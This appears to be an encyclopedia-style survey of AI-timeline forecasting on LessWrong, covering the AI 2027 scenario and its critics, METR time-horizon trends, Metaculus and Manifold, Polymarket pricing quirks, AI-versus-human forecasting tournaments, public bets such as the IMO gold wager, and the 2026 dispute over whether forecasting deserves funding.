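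Kokotajlo and Erdil later agreed on a test, described in the comments on *AI Timelines* (2023). Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, expected that within four years AI could replace the engineers he would need to run most of his machine-learning experiments. Erdil expected this to take more than fifteen years. Coding agents were already doing much of this kind of work by late 2026, so Kokotajlo's forecast seems to have come true a year before his deadline.

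### AI 2027 and the length of tasks

Kokotajlo, Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which a company automates programming early in 2027, uses its AIs to speed up AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In June 2026 it had 696 points, while a separate post that supports the story's dates by forecasting when AI will outperform the best human programmers had 35.

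One of the methods in that forecast extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. For more recent models, the doubling time appeared to be closer to four months.

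A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from one hour takes about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). In the last two columns, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in one version of the *AI 2027* model.

| First doubling | Months to a work-month, steady pace | Months to a work-month, speeding up | Months to an infinite horizon, speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 | 38 | 70 |
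| 4 months | 30 | 22 | 40 |

If the long-run trend continues at a steady pace, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month of work by mid-2029. On the faster recent trend, it would get there in the fall of 2027, almost two years earlier.

In June 2025 the user titotal posted "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", which had 376 points a year later. One of its main targets was the speeding-up curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. Starting from one second instead of one hour would not change that date, so the present ability of AI hardly matters to the forecast. titotal argued that AI 2027 gave too little reason for choosing such a curve.

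There is some reason to expect progress to speed up, because a person who can manage a one-year project probably doesn't need many new skills for a two-year one, and people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. Kokotajlo has said that the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. These arguments don't justify the 10% figure or show that this shift has begun. In a February 2026 post under the tag, Jonas Moss argued that METR's data are insufficient to distinguish between the competing curves.

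Kokotajlo noted in the comments on the 2023 dialogue that an AI with a one-day horizon, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people a day, is not the same as an AI that does a day's work as well as a person. The recent pace of growth has held up so far, though. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI was about to reach a one-day horizon. Going from one hour to an eight-hour day takes three doublings, which is a year at four months per doubling and almost two years at seven.

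In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting model. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. The shift came more from rebuilding the model than from any disappointing result that year.

### The skeptics

"A Bear Case", posted by Thane Ruthenis in March 2025, had 376 points, the same as titotal's critique. Ruthenis expected none of the known ways of improving AI to lead to AGI. Training larger models would bring diminishing returns, and even GPT-6 would be a modest improvement over earlier models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, would help with problems whose answers a computer can check, but the gains would not extend far beyond them.

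The prediction of modest improvements has done badly, since the time horizon went from about an hour in March 2025 to nearly a day in early 2026. The prediction about which skills would improve has done better. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote on LessWrong that AI can often complete very large programming tasks when the results are easy to check. Checking whether research was worth doing is much harder, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. Ruthenis's central claim, that AGI needs a new approach, remains open.

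"Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit", by the user lc, also from March 2025, makes a narrower complaint. lc worked at a startup that uses AI to find security holes in software. Since the middle of 2024, new models had scored higher on public tests but had barely improved the company's own results. Those results were useful evidence because developers can't easily train a model to do well on a test they have never seen. But the finding didn't hold for long in the same field. By October 2025, a post under LessWrong's timelines tag reported that the company AISLE had discovered three new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that experts had examined for years.

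### How the short-range forecasts scored

In "What 2026 looks like", written in 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive at the start of 2026. He pointed this out when Cotra was puzzling over their absence in 2024. His shorter-term forecasts have tended to be somewhat early. In the 2023 dialogue, he sketched a scenario in which, in early 2024, companies release a model that can operate a computer, then train it as a general assistant later that year. He later judged that the early stages had happened a few months later than in the scenario, which he had meant as a thought experiment that ran about a year faster than his real median forecast.

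In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, which they co-wrote. Progress on the measurable predictions had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, something the scenario places two years away would take about three. Although they were grading their own work, the result was unflattering, and it supports the later dates they had already adopted.

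Scores like these are limited evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. In yearly surveys that ask people to predict the next year's AI progress, those who expected AGI before 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well. People can agree on how well AI will do on tests next year and still disagree about whether high test scores will lead to AGI in three years or thirty.

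### Where the estimates stand

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in April 2026. Its August update, the latest as of late November, added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the people using it. Greenblatt also shortened his timelines in April because of what AI could do on large programming tasks. Alexander says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

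The Forecasting Research Institute got later dates from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In results published in June 2026, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, both assuming that the milestone comes this century.

Part of the gap exists because the two groups forecast different milestones. The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts when coding will be automated. The panel forecast when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, which includes law, management and much other work that a computer can't easily grade. Someone could expect the first in 2029 and the second in 2050 without contradiction. Kokotajlo would not, because he expects AI that automates research to produce the broader abilities soon afterwards. The twenty-year difference between the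 groups therefore depends less on how good AI is at programming now than on how much faster its other abilities improve once it can do all programming.

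## How do Metaculus, Manifold and bets enter, and has the forecasting been useful?

Cotra, Kokotajlo and the other timelines forecasters worked alone or in small teams. Metaculus and Manifold use different methods to combine many people's opinions into one probability.

### Two ways to combine opinions

On Metaculus, each user enters a probability and can change it later. The site publishes the median, with more weight on recent forecasts, and calls it the community prediction. If five people enter 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 95% on the same day, the median is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the last person had entered 99%.

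Manifold is a market that runs on play money. A "yes" share pays 100 units if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% when the price is 60 expects to gain 10 units a share, so they buy, which pushes the price up. People who stake more move the price more, so a single confident trader can outweigh many cautious ones. The user who writes a question also judges the outcome. *Forecasting & Prediction* singles out this feature and the site's ease of use.

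nikos's *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* (March 2023) compared the two sites on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. For each question, it averaged each site's Brier score over the same period. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions.

That lead is not convincing, because many of the questions concerned the war in Ukraine and so were not independent. The questions also favored Metaculus, where they originated and had far more forecasters. nikos, who disclosed that he worked for Metaculus, pointed out that a Manifold trader could profit from a bot that copied the Metaculus forecast, and that such a bot would also close the gap. The result is best read as describing only these two sites in early 2023.

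### How they reach LessWrong

Metaculus staff announce tournaments, features and results on LessWrong, usually to a small audience. As of 18 September 2026, their post about making the site's code open source had 44 points, a forecasting series on the US aid agency USAID had 9, and an early report on AI forecasters had 53. Manifold appears more often as a tool that LessWrong users choose to use. In 2022 the user spencerg offered $13,000 in prizes, through a Manifold tournament, to people who could change a funder's mind about its grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific LessWrong writer, posted house rules for Manifold markets, which are useful because the author of a Manifold question decides the answer.

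In November 2020, LessWrong also introduced widgets that let readers enter a probability within a post. The announcement had 243 points, more than any of the Metaculus posts above. Other tools let people keep a private record of their calibration. PredictionBook, the source of Dillon's data, dates from about 2009, and Fatebook followed in July 2023. Fatebook's makers advertise it as the fastest way to make and track predictions.

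### When a price is not a probability

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, were paying about 3 cents for a share that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ returned that year. Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, asked why in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, the second most popular post under the forecasting tag. According to Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*, he ruled out religious conviction, jokes and hopes that the market would be resolved incorrectly. He preferred an explanation from his friend Jesse Richardson, a trader, based on the cost of tying up money.

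A "no" share bought at 97 cents pays $1 at the end of the year, a gain of about 3% over nine months, or roughly 4% a year. US Treasury bills paid about the same at the time, so a trader who is certain that Jesus will not return has little reason to buy "no" and push the price of "yes" lower. A "yes" share ties up only 3 cents, and people who don't expect him to return may still buy it. They can hope that "no" holders will later sell to free up cash for other bets, which would raise the price of "yes".

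Suppose the true chance of an event is *p*, and traders want a gain of *r* for leaving their money in the market until it closes. They will pay at most (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*) for a "no" share, so they have no reason to push "yes" below

1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)

With *p* at zero and *r* at 3%, this comes to 2.9 cents, close to the actual price.

Neyman's election joke follows from the same reasoning, because traders want more cash in election years. In June 2024, Polymarket's price implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky, but Neyman thought the chance was about 1%. A bet on the Republicans cost 93.5 cents and was worth 99 cents on average by his estimate, a gain of almost 6% by November. Neyman puts the annual return at 16%, which traders were passing up to keep money free for other bets. He guessed that a market on Jesus returning in 2024 would have traded at about 5%.

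The "no" side of the 2025 market won, and Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) puts the total staked at $3.3 million. A side bet distorted the price of the 2026 market. The price had been around 2.5 cents when a second market opened on whether it would be above 5 cents during one hour in February. InGame reported that people then bought "yes" in the first market, and its price reached 4.7 cents. Polymarket publicized the rise, but the lawyer Ted Frank explained in Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket* that it came from traders trying to win the side bet.

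Tied-up money matters most for distant events, including many that LessWrong users care about. If traders want a 4% annual return, then under the formula they have no reason to push the price of an impossible event 20 years away below 54 cents. Cheap loans against "no" shares, which one of Neyman's commenters suggested, would reduce the problem, and so would paying interest on stakes. Metaculus avoids it because its users don't stake money.

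### AI forecasters against professionals

Since 2024 Metaculus has held tournaments to compare AI bots with ten professional forecasters it chooses for their records on the site. The bots answer about 300 or more questions. The professionals answer about 100 of the same questions in private, so that the bots can't copy them. Metaculus uses the remaining questions to pick the ten best bots, then combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Because it picks the bots on separate questions, a lucky run on the shared ones can't get a bot onto the team.

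For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities the bots and humans gave to what happened. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
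| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In October 2025, Metaculus reported that humans had clearly led the bots over 93 questions that spring, and that every professional had beaten every bot. The bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 49% chance when the professionals gave it 60%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, from September 2026, reports a score of −1.25 over 99 questions, which corresponds to the bots giving the outcome 59% when the professionals gave it 60%.

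The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot. The confidence interval includes a small lead for either side, and Metaculus warns readers not to call the result a tie. Newer models probably account for much of the improvement, since the leading bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later. The software around the models also seems to matter more than it did. Metaculus's best simple bot, which gives a model some news and one standard prompt, fell from second place in spring 2025 to eighteenth in 2026.

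Other tests from July 2026 also found AI and human forecasters close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected human forecasts for that test in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reported that humans took the top two places in the latest Metaculus Cup and a bot came third. He judged the best humans and bots too close to separate, with the bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance.

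### Bets between named people

In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. No money was at stake. If AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, because 16% is twice 8% (log₂ 16/8 = 1). By the same rule, a failure would have earned Christiano only log₂ 92/84, or about 0.13 bits. Both men thought failure likely, so it would have been weak evidence about which of them was right.

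Yudkowsky and Christiano hadn't fully agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. The difference confused traders when somebody turned the bet into a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and Christiano asked them to use his version.

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted OpenAI's announcement of 19 July that a model had reached gold-medal level in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Yudkowsky's forecast was better on either reading. One bit is modest evidence about the two men's wider views, but Christiano had said beforehand that he expected a gold to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

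*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with Michael Vassar on the same contest. Most of the terms came from a Metaculus question, and Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. The 2025 result appears to meet those terms. Vassar asked his opponent by email how to turn winning such bets into "people actually updating".

Matthew Barnett, who had bet against short AI timelines, conceded in 2023, before the deadline. Bets like this leave a clear record of who expected what, but each person has made too few to rule out luck.

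### The dispute over usefulness

In April 2026 the user mabramov published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He had been Manifold's top-ranked forecaster for about a year and had made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He argued that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on it without a tangible gain, and contrasted this with hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He thought forecasting persisted in the community's culture because it is fun and feels productive. He also thought that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly be buying forecasts on important questions rather than building more platforms.

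The $100 million is a rough estimate from grant spreadsheets. mabramov had listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, as receiving millions, but agreed to correct the post after the group replied that it had not. In *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, Ben S. wrote that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had spent about $50 million over almost a decade. That is closer to $5 million a year than the $10 million Ben S. gave. One commenter noted that the funder's Forecasting Fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025 alone, so recent spending was well above the average.

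The fund had already closed when mabramov's post appeared. Coefficient Giving lists it as inactive since 30 March 2026, though the organization still makes some forecasting grants through other programs. mabramov welcomed the closure but expected those grants to total at least $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, partly agreed with him. Lifland thought crowd forecasts on precisely worded questions had a poor record of being useful so far, though he expected them to help more as advanced AI gets closer. He was more excited about work like *AI 2027*, which he valued more for its new ways of thinking about a problem than for its numbers. He called his decision to repeat his yearly AI forecasting survey in 2026 "borderline", even though it took him only 18 hours to set up.

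Ben S. defended the platforms as public infrastructure, like Wikipedia, whose benefits are real but hard to measure. He argued that they inform tens of thousands of people a day, draw newcomers into effective altruism and make it harder to keep lying in public. Some of his examples, such as his own route into the community, are personal and believable, but others are guesses. He wrote that forecasting likely helped the Democrats keep the House of Representatives close in 2024, but he cited no decision that a forecast had changed.

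Another commenter credited markets with improving election coverage. In 2016, prominent outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning, and the commenter had since seen more reasonable figures, often taken from markets. This is plausible, but the commenter offered only personal experience, and analysts had good reason to become more cautious after 2016 anyway.

Some anecdotal evidence also suggests that forecasting can help identify talent. A lawyer wrote that a strong Metaculus record had led to work with Epoch AI that they couldn't have got otherwise. mabramov suspected that most successful forecasters would have done well without forecasting, and he didn't think funders had recruited much this way.

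On the EA Forum, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed AI companies and government agencies, but most of the details were confidential. The best public example is a tournament whose forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. That forecast helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and its announcement cited the tournament. Forecasts therefore affected at least one funding decision, so "no tangible gains" is too strong, but the example doesn't show whether the resulting grants did any good. The chief executive also admitted to being "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI progress.

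The economist Eva Vivalt had firmer evidence, but it was about accuracy. When mabramov said that asking three smart people would work better than asking a crowd, Vivalt answered that this is also forecasting, and that research shows how to do it well. In her own work, averaging forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments brought the total reduction to 84%. Averaging even five forecasts gave much of the benefit. She uses such forecasts to decide how large an experiment needs to be. But she didn't know of any randomized trial testing whether forecasts improve decisions, and was working on one herself.

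Several defenders expected AI to make forecasting more useful by making it cheap. Alexander paid $8 to ask an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and five minutes later it gave him 7%. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. He then asked the two AIs about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was putting much of its money and energy into. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. Alexander admitted that this worried him, but he decided that such forecasters were probably unreliable on this kind of question, and he kept hoping for the treaty.
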